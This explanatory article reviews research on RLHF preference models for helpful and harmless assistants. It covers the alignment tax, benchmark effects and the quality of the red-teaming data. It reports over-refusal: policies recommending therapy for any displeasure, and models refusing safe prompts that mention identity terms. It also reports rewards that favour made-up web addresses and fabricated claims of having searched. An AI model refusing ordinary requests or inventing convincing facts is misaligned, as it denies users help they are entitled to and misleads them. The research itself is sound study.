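# Preference modelling and RLHF for helpful and harmless assistants: effects on benchmarks and specialised skills

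## How assistants are trained on human preferences, and why a cost was expected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answer is better. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text and often fails to answer questions or requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe asking GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. The request was in French, and GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments. A model of the same size trained with RLHF wrote the story. Developers also use RLHF to teach models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests.

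Training a model to please people, and sometimes to refuse them, could make it worse at everything else. Developers don't reward the model during this training for knowing chemistry or writing Python that runs, so those skills could decay while its answers become more agreeable. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by training assistants of seven sizes. They reported that the large assistants did better on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), that the small ones did worse, and that helpfulness and harmlessness partly conflicted. These findings depend on what the researchers asked people, how they turned the replies into a reward, and which untrained model they used for comparison.

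### Who decides what "helpful" means

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers, people who do paid tasks through online platforms, decide what counted as helpful and harmless. Their stated goal was to find out whether the training worked, "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean". In the helpfulness task, workers held open-ended conversations with a model, asked it for any help that text can give, and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the harmlessness task they did red-teaming, which means they tried to get the model to behave badly, for instance to help plan a bank robbery or use toxic language.

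Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had come closer to a definition in an earlier paper from the same company, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote that a helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it needs and redirects an ill-informed request. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with a dangerous act, and takes care with sensitive advice. They added that what people count as harmful varies with culture and context, and that the two aims clearly conflict when someone asks for help with something harmful.

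The 2022 crowdworkers did receive some guidance. According to the longer instructions for the helpfulness task, the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. The workers were also told that lying isn't helpful. A message to the regular workers suggested treating factual errors about vital information as a kind of harm when red-teaming. The helpfulness data therefore reflect some preference for harmlessness, and both datasets reflect some preference for honesty.

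Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made a different choice for the InstructGPT models. They prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and then asked people to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. InstructGPT therefore had little or no training in refusal, so learning to refuse is unlikely to have caused any loss of ability.

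### From a human choice to a score

RLHF uses comparisons between two answers to the same message. In Anthropic's interface, a worker wrote a message, chose between two replies, and continued the conversation from there. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

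People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer a model produces in training, so the researchers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict human choices. It takes a conversation ending in an answer and gives that answer a single score. Anthropic trained its preference models in three stages: ordinary language-model training, then training on public data in which people had already ranked or corrected text (Stack Exchange, Reddit, Wikipedia edits), and finally one pass over the crowdworkers' comparisons.

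If answer A gets the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Only the difference counts. Adding five points to every score would leave each prediction as it was. To train the model one needs a penalty for bad predictions, and the usual one, which Ouyang and colleagues write out for InstructGPT, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

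loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer).

Suppose the preference model scores A one point above B. The formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or a 73% chance that a person picks A. The same gap is about 174 points in Elo, the chess rating system that Anthropic also used to rank its assistants. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Confident mistakes produce a larger loss. If the model had scored A three points above B and the person had picked B, the loss would have been 3.05. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the prediction was confidently wrong.

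OpenAI got more comparisons from each prompt by having labelers rank between four and nine answers to it. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team then processed all the pairs from a prompt together, which stopped the overfitting.

A high score from a preference model is a prediction that a particular group of paid workers would like an answer. It reflects accuracy only to the extent that those workers noticed accuracy and cared about it.

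### Reinforcement learning against the score

The researchers now train a language model, called the policy. In each step, the policy receives a prompt and writes one answer, the preference model scores that answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Anthropic used about 137,000 prompts from its crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 that a large language model wrote to imitate good human queries. Most runs limited answers to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a short paragraph.

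Both companies used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected, lowers the probability of those that scored worse, and limits the size of each step. With Anthropic's setting of 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing from moving a probability more than a fifth up or down within one update. The limit applies to each update only. Over thousands of updates a policy can still travel a long way from where it began, and for that there is a second restraint, in the reward itself:

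total reward = r_PM − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

Here r_PM is the preference model's score, and KL stands for the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of its starting point. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The factor λ sets how many points are deducted per unit of divergence. Anthropic used a very low value, 0.001. Bai and colleagues note that the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the deduction was less than 0.1 points. When two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the preference model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. In their experiments it did little to hold the policy near its starting point, so it cannot explain why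 the large models kept their abilities.

The two companies also started from different models. Ouyang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labelers wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Bai and colleagues skipped this step and started from a context-distilled model. Askell and colleagues had made a base model behave like an assistant by placing 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. Context distillation trains a model to give the same probabilities without the conversations as it would give with them. Bai and colleagues regard it as much closer to prompting than to a real training stage.

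Anthropic's reward has no term for knowledge, reasoning or the prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI's first version didn't either. After the team saw scores fall on several public benchmarks, it added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting its original training text well.

### What the Anthropic comparisons contain

Anthropic gathered its human comparisons, the HH data, in three batches as its models improved.

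| Batch | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, showing the best of several answers (usually 16) by preference score | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF models, renewed roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Most of the published results use the first two batches, which the team calls the static data and which contain 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming. The two sets differ even more in quality than in size. The helpfulness data came from progressively better models, while all but 2,000 of the red-teaming comparisons concern answers from the project's weakest model. A preference model trained on this mixture therefore gets good and very good examples of help, but almost all its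 examples of handling harmful requests come from a model with no preference training.

In the red-teaming task, workers picked the *more harmful* of the two answers, and the conversation continued from it. Anthropic wanted them to be free to trick and exploit the model fully, since the company was also studying how models fail. For training, the researchers treated the chosen answer as the worse one. But continuing from the more harmful answer meant that red-teaming dialogues tended to get worse as they went on, while helpfulness dialogues tended to get better. After the first turn, the data rarely contain excellent replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues came to think that this had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and that it contributed to excessive refusal. They advised others to have people choose the better answer.

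The team selected its regular workers by how well they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. It did not filter them by whether their choices agreed with the researchers'. The "human preferences" in this literature are often those of a few dozen people, and early in this project about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data.

The researchers used this data to train models of seven sizes, which Askell and colleagues list by parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a network: 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion. Each is very roughly four times the size of the one before. With this range, the researchers could test whether any loss of performance from the training depends on size, which a study of a single model cannot do. However, almost all the answers that the crowdworkers compared came from 52-billion-parameter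 models. Small models write quite different answers, and the preference model's scores for those are less trustworthy. If small models perform badly, the cause could be their size, this mismatch with the data, or both.

### The alignment tax

The term for this feared drawback, *alignment tax*, is older than these experiments. The first known use listed in Wiktionary is from a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The readings in the EA Forum's entry on the term include a 2017 page by Yudkowsky titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, where AGI stands for artificial general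 intelligence. This suggests that the original worry was at least partly about development time.

In its broad sense, "alignment tax" (also called "safety tax" on the EA Forum) covers anything extra spent or given up to make an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry, this can include developers' time, computing and performance as well as money. For RLHF, the extra computing was small. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or under 2% as much. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.)

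Researchers who train language models have come to use "alignment tax" in a narrower sense, to mean a loss of ability on other tasks. Askell and colleagues used it this way in 2021 when they checked whether their long assistant prompt made models worse at language and coding tests. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the benchmark losses that followed their RLHF training. Bai and colleagues added the term "alignment bonus" for a gain.

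The size of the alignment tax matters because someone has to decide whether to accept it. LessWrong describes the two extremes. If alignment doesn't reduce performance, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and if it eliminates performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Ouyang and colleagues argue that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that customers would have an incentive to use models that are less aligned and more capable. Christiano distinguished two responses, which are to get people to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination between firms, or to reduce it. Work on RLHF and its variants is almost entirely aimed at reducing the tax.

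There were decent grounds for expecting a loss of ability. The general reason is that networks can forget. Further training changes the same parameters that hold what a network has already learned, and nothing prevents those changes from damaging an old skill if the new task never exercises it. RLHF prompts are mostly everyday conversation. Anthropic's contained hardly any code, for example.

The reward is another concern, because it tracks how an answer strikes a reader. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred answers containing made-up web addresses, which they could have checked with a click. A policy trained to win such approval may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and training does not penalise errors that are too subtle for the workers to catch. Training for harmlessness also encourages evasive answers, because these are often the safest replies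 to awkward questions.

Researchers also had precedents for expecting a cost. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which efforts to make models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups. In Askell and colleagues' tests, a prompt alone lowered the scores of small models, presumably because it confused them, while large models did about as well with it as without.

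That last result also supports the opposite expectation, and Bai and colleagues build on it. They argue that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", and that large networks can hold many capabilities at once because they need fewer examples to learn a new task and forget less of the old ones. On this view, small models should lose some performance because they have little spare capacity, and the loss should shrink with scale. The argument is plausible, but it implies only that losses will be small in large models. An actual gain needs a further explanation, most likely that a base model has abilities it does not display when asked a plain question, and that training in following instructions brings them out.

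### A loss compared with what?

If that is right, the measured tax depends a good deal on how well the researchers drew out the baseline model's abilities. They could choose from at least three baselines.

The obvious baseline for an RLHF model is the plain base model. The measured difference then includes everything that separates the RLHF model from a text predictor, even the basic habit of answering the question. Another baseline is the base model with a good prompt, which supplies much of that habit without changing any parameters. A third is a model after supervised fine-tuning, which has already learned the habit from examples, so any remaining difference comes from the reinforcement learning.

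Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 prompted with a few examples of instruction-following in 71%. The prompt was the best that two team members found after searching for an hour each, and a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

On coding, the choice of baseline even determines whether RLHF appears to help or hurt. Bai and colleagues gave their usual RLHF training to a 52-billion-parameter model that already specialised in Python, and it then wrote slightly better programs. But the model without RLHF did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of coding examples. The comparison with the unprompted model is the relevant one for someone who will type a bare request, while the comparison with the prompted model is better evidence of whether the training added any skill.

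A drop in benchmark scores attributed to "RLHF" covers different training stages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the two companies started reinforcement learning from different kinds of model. When InstructGPT scores below GPT-3 on a test, the drop reflects both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and only a comparison with the intermediate model can separate the two. Anthropic's models had no such supervised stage, so their gains and losses come from reinforcement learning and context distillation.

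### Zero-shot and few-shot tests

Benchmarks are similarly ambiguous, because there are two standard ways of giving them. In a zero-shot test, the model is given only the question. In a few-shot test, it is first given several other questions with their correct answers. These examples are part of the input text, and the model's parameters do not change in either kind of test.

One science question Anthropic used was why photosynthesis is the foundation of most food webs, with four statements to choose from. The usual way to mark such a question is to check whether the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. A base model may have learned that sunlight is the energy source for nearly all ecosystems and still do badly on the zero-shot version, because in its training text many things could follow a question with four options. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt makes it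 clear what should come next.

Zero-shot and few-shot scores therefore measure somewhat different things. Zero-shot scores depend on both knowledge and a readiness to do what the question requires, and preference training works directly on that readiness. In few-shot tests, the examples in the prompt already give the base model most of that help. If RLHF raises the zero-shot score but leaves the few-shot score unchanged, which is roughly what Bai and colleagues report for their large models, the model has probably become easier to use without gaining or losing much knowledge. A fall in both scores would be better evidence that it had lost knowledge.

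On this basis, Bai and colleagues suggest that a model that truly follows instructions should need no worked examples, so its zero-shot score should match the few-shot score of an untrained model. They say their own models were very far from meeting this demanding standard.

Small details of format can also affect scores. When Anthropic's tests listed the answer options, large models tended to do better and small ones worse than without the list. On some benchmarks this made scores jump abruptly at a certain model size, which looked like a sudden gain in understanding. Bai and colleagues call that impression arguably misleading.

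## Experiments on preference models that mix helpful and harmless data

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict before reinforcement learning begins, because the preference model has to combine both kinds of judgement into a single score. Researchers can test for this conflict by counting how often the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better in pairs it has not seen, which random guessing would do half the time. In red-teaming pairs, the answer labelled as better is the one the worker did not pick as more harmful.

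### Changing the share of helpful data

Bai and colleagues trained preference models on eleven mixtures of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all red-teaming in steps of 10%. They had about 42,000 red-teaming comparisons and kept every mixture to that total, so that no model could do better just by training on more data. They then tested each model on both kinds of comparison.

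Preference models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a much lower score means that the model has learned to prefer the wrong answer. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house without a key. Answer A explains how to open the lock, and answer B politely declines. B is the preferred answer in the red-teaming data. But in the helpfulness data, people mostly preferred full answers to empty ones, so a model trained only on that data might give A a score of 1.5 and B a score of −0.5. With that two-point gap, it predicts an 88% chance that people prefer A. It will make the same mistake on most similar pairs, and if such pairs make up much of the test, its accuracy will fall well below 50%.

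Preference models did much better when their training data included both helpful and harmless examples, and large models were less sensitive to the proportions. As the mix varied, large models' average accuracy on the two kinds of pair rose steeply from either extreme and was fairly flat in between. Small models' accuracy rose gradually to a more distinct peak in the middle. A developer can therefore misjudge the proportions for a 52-billion-parameter preference model without losing much accuracy, but has to choose them carefully for a small one.

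Keeping the total fixed has a drawback. An even mixture contains only 21,000 comparisons of each kind, so a model trained on it might do worse on helpfulness than a helpful-only model simply because it saw half as many examples. This effect is probably small. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of models trained on helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

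Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Large preference models learned to judge summaries alongside the HH data with no loss on either, so mixing data does not in itself hurt performance.

The researchers also tried keeping all the static data and changing how much each kind counted in training:

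total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

The static data contain more than two helpfulness comparisons for every red-teaming comparison, so helpfulness dominates when λ is 1. Average accuracy over the two kinds was higher with λ at 2 or 3, which roughly cancels the imbalance. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percentage points for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5 for the 52-billion-parameter model. For comparison, the formula above gives a total difference of about six points between models of those two sizes.

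### Sorting requests before scoring answers

Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may first classify a conversation as an ordinary request or a harmful one, then score the answer by the standard for that type of request. They conjecture that larger models do better because they classify more reliably.

If a model could perfectly distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, helpfulness and harmlessness would hardly conflict. The model would score a refusal low after a question about soup and high after a question about burglary. The two goals would conflict only on requests that the model cannot classify, which it has to judge by some compromise between the standards. This would also explain the loss-weighting result. A small model cannot classify as many requests, so it would misjudge more of the ordinary ones when a high λ pushes the compromise towards caution.

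A separate experiment in the same paper offers some indirect support. The researchers recorded the activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes text) that helpfulness prompts produced, and measured how far a new prompt's activations lay from them. In the best layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, a randomly chosen red-teaming prompt lay further away than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Smaller models did worse. After the researchers trained a simple classifier with only ten harmful examples, the largest model reached 94% and the smallest 86%.

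Larger networks separate the two kinds of prompt better, although even a tiny one does it fairly well. But the experiment tests only whether a network contains the information needed to tell them apart, not whether a preference model uses it when scoring answers. Bai and colleagues present the conjecture only as a possibility.

### Fifty-four small preference models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) revisited the question with public models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, published in June and revised in October. They started from six language models: SmolLM2 with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, all under a billion parameters. They trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed preference model from each on the HH data, and repeated this with three random seeds,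 for a total of 54 models.

Unlike in Anthropic's set-up, their mixed models trained on the whole dataset of 161,000 comparisons, while each single-kind model trained on its own part. A mixed model therefore saw as much helpfulness data as the helpful-only model, so if it scores lower, a shortage of examples cannot be the reason.

The other difference is that Tanwar and Atanasova added a scoring layer to an ordinary language model and trained it directly on the HH data, whereas Anthropic's models first went through preference-model pretraining, an intermediate stage on public comparisons. Bai and colleagues ran that stage at a tenth of the learning rate of ordinary language-model training, and the final stage on crowdworkers' comparisons at a hundredth. Anthropic's models had already been trained to tell better text from worse before they reached the HH data. Tanwar and Atanasova's models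 had to learn this from the HH data alone, along with the difference between helpful and harmless, which may have made it harder for them to learn from mixed data.

The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on unseen HH pairs of the kind or kinds it trained on. The last column compares the mixed model's accuracy with the average for its two single-kind counterparts.

| Starting model | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Shortfall of mixed model (points) |
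|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 4 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 6 |

In the SmolLM2 family, mixing hurts performance less as models get larger, as Bai and colleagues would have predicted, but this isn't true of the GPT-2 family. GPT-2 is a weak test of the prediction, though, because the large version was no better than the small one even when it trained on helpfulness alone. Tanwar and Atanasova list a single learning rate for all their models, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The GPT-2 large models trained on mixed data also varied far more between seeds than any others.

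They then tested all the models on three public benchmarks for preference models, counting chat and reasoning tasks as helpfulness and safety tasks as harmlessness. The below-chance result from 2022 reappeared. On dangerous requests that a model should refuse, the helpful-only models scored the refusal higher 0.2% of the time. On innocent requests that sound alarming, the harmless-only models scored a proper answer higher 6% of the time. The mixed models preferred the right response 42% of the time on the dangerous requests and 64% on the innocent ones.

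Mixing the data reduced these models' performance on harmlessness much more than on helpfulness. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged no more than two points below the helpful-only ones at any size. On the harmlessness tasks, the SmolLM2 mixed models trailed the harmless-only ones by 19 points at 135 million parameters, 8 at 360 million and less than half a point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 gaps were between 9 and 13 points, with no clear trend by size. Nearly three-quarters of the HH data concern helpfulness, so an unweighted mixture favours it. In the 2022 experiments, poorly proportioned mixtures reduced the performance of small models most.

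These findings are compatible with the 2022 claim about scale. All six starting models are smaller than Anthropic's 2.7-billion-parameter model, which puts them in the range where Bai and colleagues also found that mixing did the most harm. Tanwar and Atanasova say that limited computing resources kept them to small models, so their results cannot show what happens at 13 or 52 billion parameters.

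### What "behavioural retention" measures

Tanwar and Atanasova draw a more pessimistic conclusion, that joint training preserves only part of what the single-kind models learned. They base it largely on a measure they call behavioural retention. Take all the test items that the helpful-only model, the harmless-only model or both get right. Retention is the fraction of those items that the mixed model also gets right:

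retention = |C_mixed ∩ (C_helpful ∪ C_harmless)| / |C_helpful ∪ C_harmless|

Each C is the set of items that the corresponding model scores correctly. The average was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. Values ranged from 0.24 on a set of trick questions, in which the more attractive answer doesn't do what the user asked, to 0.96 on one set of ordinary instruction-following questions.

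The retention figure of 0.567 depends on which items are counted, so it does not show that the mixed model lost 43% of its abilities. When a test offers two answers and the single-kind models disagree, one of them must be right, regardless of why, so the item is always included in the calculation. If they disagreed on every item, retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy. The actual retention is not far from the mixed models' average accuracy, which was about 50% on the helpfulness tasks and 61% on the harmlessness tasks.

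On the trick questions with the lowest retention, the harmless-only models were right 74% of the time, the helpful-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust against superficially helpful answers. But on the ordinary instruction-following questions, these harmless-only models picked the better answer only about one time in six. A model that marks down whichever answer looks more helpful would produce both results. If the harmless-only models were doing this, the mixed models did not lose a real skill.

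### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. They ranked the neurons in each model's feed-forward layers by how strongly they responded on average to the model's training data. They then ablated the top 10% (set their activations to zero) and measured how the model's accuracy changed.

On average, ablation lowered the harmless-only models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and the helpful-only models' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7. The harmless-only models improved slightly on helpfulness, and the helpful-only models gained about 5 points on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the ablated neurons promote one goal and hinder the other. The effects varied widely between models. The harmless-only models lost 24 points when based on the largest SmolLM2 and none when based on GPT-2 large.

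The gains could also come from general damage to the models' scoring, rather than from removing neurons that suppressed the opposite goal. Ablation pushed the models' scores towards zero, and a model whose scores carry less information will drift towards chance, so its accuracy will fall where it was high and rise where it was far below 50%. The harmless-only models follow this pattern closely. Their accuracy dropped from 99% to 71% on requests they should refuse and rose from 6% to 33% on innocent requests they should answer. It also fell on the trick questions, a helpfulness task on which it had started above 50%.

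About half of the neurons on either the helpful or the harmless list were on both, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random in the same proportions from each layer. When Tanwar and Atanasova ablated these shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons that were on only one list lowered accuracy by about one point or not at all.

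To test whether the shared neurons work the same way for helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers copied the neurons' activations into the mixed model from the helpful-only model and, separately, from the harmless-only model. They scored a task +1 if both sets of activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score on harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, close to no effect.

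The evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness use the same neurons in incompatible ways comes from eight safety tasks in small models. It is consistent with the idea that small networks lack the capacity to represent the two standards separately. If that idea is right, the overlap should shrink in larger models, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Every accuracy figure on the HH data is calculated as if the crowdworkers' choices were correct. Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the test pairs themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues describe as poor compared with similar projects. If researchers and workers were equally reliable and made mistakes independently, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about three times in four.

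The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This can happen because a model trained on many noisy judgements can average out some of the individual errors. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the 320 pairs were unusually hard, since the model's accuracy on them was several points lower than on the full test set. With labels this noisy, a preference model that is right 72% of the time may already have learned most of what it can from them, and a difference of a point or two between models means little.

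The labels also become harder to predict as the answers improve. Anthropic's final preference model was right on 74% of pairs from the earliest batch, 70% from the rejection-sampling batch and 67% from the online batch.

Accuracy measures only how often a preference model gives the higher score to the answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between scores, so it matters whether the model is *calibrated*, meaning that when it predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer an answer, they prefer it about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Models trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with their choices more often than the scores implied.

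Tanwar and Atanasova likewise found that mixed models gave scores closer to zero than single-kind models did, even when the mixed models chose the right answer. They interpret this as weaker calibration, but they looked at the spread of the scores and did not compare predicted probabilities with people's choices. Scores closer to zero can be appropriate if the model has good reason to be unsure which standard applies.

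To test the preference model without relying on the crowdworkers, Bai and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written earlier to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% that another research group had reported for people. It also gave clearly lower scores to chatbot replies that outside researchers had marked as harmful. Both results suggest that the model had learned more than the habits of a few crowdworkers.

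The preference model was confidently wrong on three of the helpful-honest-harmless comparisons, all concerning honesty. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the worse one, it claims to have searched and gives a fluent account with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The model strongly favoured the worse answer. Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote these answers, which made them unfamiliar to a model trained only on answers from language models. Three errors barely affect the 86% score, but a policy that learned to exploit this weakness would get high rewards for making things up.

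### What the red-teaming workers had to choose from

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough outside check of the data. The researchers took a random tenth of the 42,000 red-teaming comparisons and hand-labelled the answer chosen as more harmless in each. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or said that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse.

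Chehbouni and colleagues labelled the conversations themselves, with only one person judging each, so the exact percentages are open to dispute. They are consistent with what Bai and colleagues had said about the lack of good replies to harmful requests. They also suggest another explanation for the below-chance results. A preference model trained only on these comparisons learns that a confused non-answer often beats a coherent reply, so it will misjudge pairs about cooking or homework. A helpful-only model may reject the "harmless" choice because it is gibberish, whether or not the model also favours compliance. Some of the measured conflict therefore comes from poor-quality replies. The rest would presumably remain with better data, and Chehbouni and colleagues accept that the goals conflict when someone asks for instructions for killing a person.

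They also found problems with the requests. Workers had no set definition of harm, so some asked about violent crimes while others asked the model what it would write in alphabet soup. Conversations in the helpfulness half of the dataset are often about food, history or holidays, while those in the red-teaming half contain slurs and mentions of theft and drugs. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming half, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness half.

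One hypothesis is that large models sort requests before scoring answers. A model can separate the helpful data from the harmless data by vocabulary, without detecting whether a request would lead to harm. Such a model would do well on held-out pairs from the same dataset but misclassify an innocent question as an attack because of one word in it.

Chehbouni and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 large and two other older models of just under three billion parameters. They trained the models by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. After training on helpfulness data alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts and almost no safe ones. After training on the full HH data, they refused between 44% and 63% of the unsafe prompts, but also between 16% and 34% of the safe ones. GPT-2 refused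 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older".

After every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms was removed, two of the three models refused fewer safe prompts. GPT-2's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 34% to 23%. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing less overall.

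The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the refusal figures include many apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone. The training also began by having the models imitate the preferred answers, including confused ones. Anthropic's method has no such step, so its policies may be less prone to such apologies.

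Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness reflects a defect in one dataset, and that the field has mistaken it for a general rule. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the Anthropic study and found that half of them mention the trade-off or an alignment tax, usually as a necessary consequence of making models safe. Determining how much of the conflict comes from the data would require repeating the mixture experiment with red-teaming comparisons in which the preferred answer is a competent refusal.

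### From ranking pairs to training a policy

A preference model that ranks pairs well can still produce a bad assistant. Ranking only requires choosing between two existing answers, but reinforcement learning trains the policy towards whatever answers score highest, and these may be unlike any in the pairs.

Partway through their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Measuring a preference model's accuracy on comparison pairs does not reveal this problem. The more cautious answer in a red-teaming pair is usually the right choice, so a model that always rewards caution will look accurate. When the researchers examined the policy's own answers, they found that its scores on red-teaming prompts were near the top of the range seen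 in the comparison data, since a flat refusal is easy to learn and few answers score higher. Its scores on helpfulness prompts were unremarkable.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. The finished assistant's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as the preference model, so two developers could train quite different assistants with the same one.

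The preference model's scores also predicted much more improvement than crowdworkers perceived when Anthropic had them compare versions of its final assistants from different points in training. Much of the gap arose because the policy had been trained to write a single reply at the end of a dialogue produced by other models, while the crowdworkers talked with the new assistants from the start.

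## Benchmark scores before and after preference training

Researchers measure an alignment tax by giving a model the same tests before and after preference training. The early comparisons conflict. Anthropic's large models scored slightly higher after RLHF, while OpenAI's largest model lost about 20 points on one test. But the two companies used almost entirely different tests, and a model can score badly even when it knows the answers.

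### Adding only a prompt

Askell and colleagues tested the mildest intervention by running Anthropic's models with and without the 14 example conversations before each question. They also tested the context-distilled versions. When they used the prompt, they also phrased each problem as a person's request to an assistant, so the measured effect of the prompt includes any effect of that rewording.

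One of the tests was Lambada, in which a model reads a passage and supplies the last word. One passage breaks off after "I don't care about", and the model needs the earlier text to work out that the missing word is "signs". Both the prompt and context distillation lowered scores slightly, and the drop was about the same at every model size, even 52 billion parameters. Changing the layout of the passages affected scores much more than the prompt did, so an accidental difference in layout could easily create or remove a drop of this size.

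On two tests of Python programming, the same prompt made small models clearly worse and the two largest noticeably better.

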